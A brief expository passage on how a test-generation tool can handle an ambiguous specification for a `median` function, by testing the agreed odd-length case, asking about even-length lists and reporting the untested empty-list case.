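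Abstaining makes sense when nobody can answer, or when the answer isn't worth the effort of getting it, but a real bug may then go unreported. A tool can reduce this risk by abstaining only on the doubtful part and reporting what it left out. For `median`, it could write tests for odd-length lists straight away, because all three intentions give the same result there. It could ask the programmer about the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and leave the empty list untested until someone decides how to handle it.
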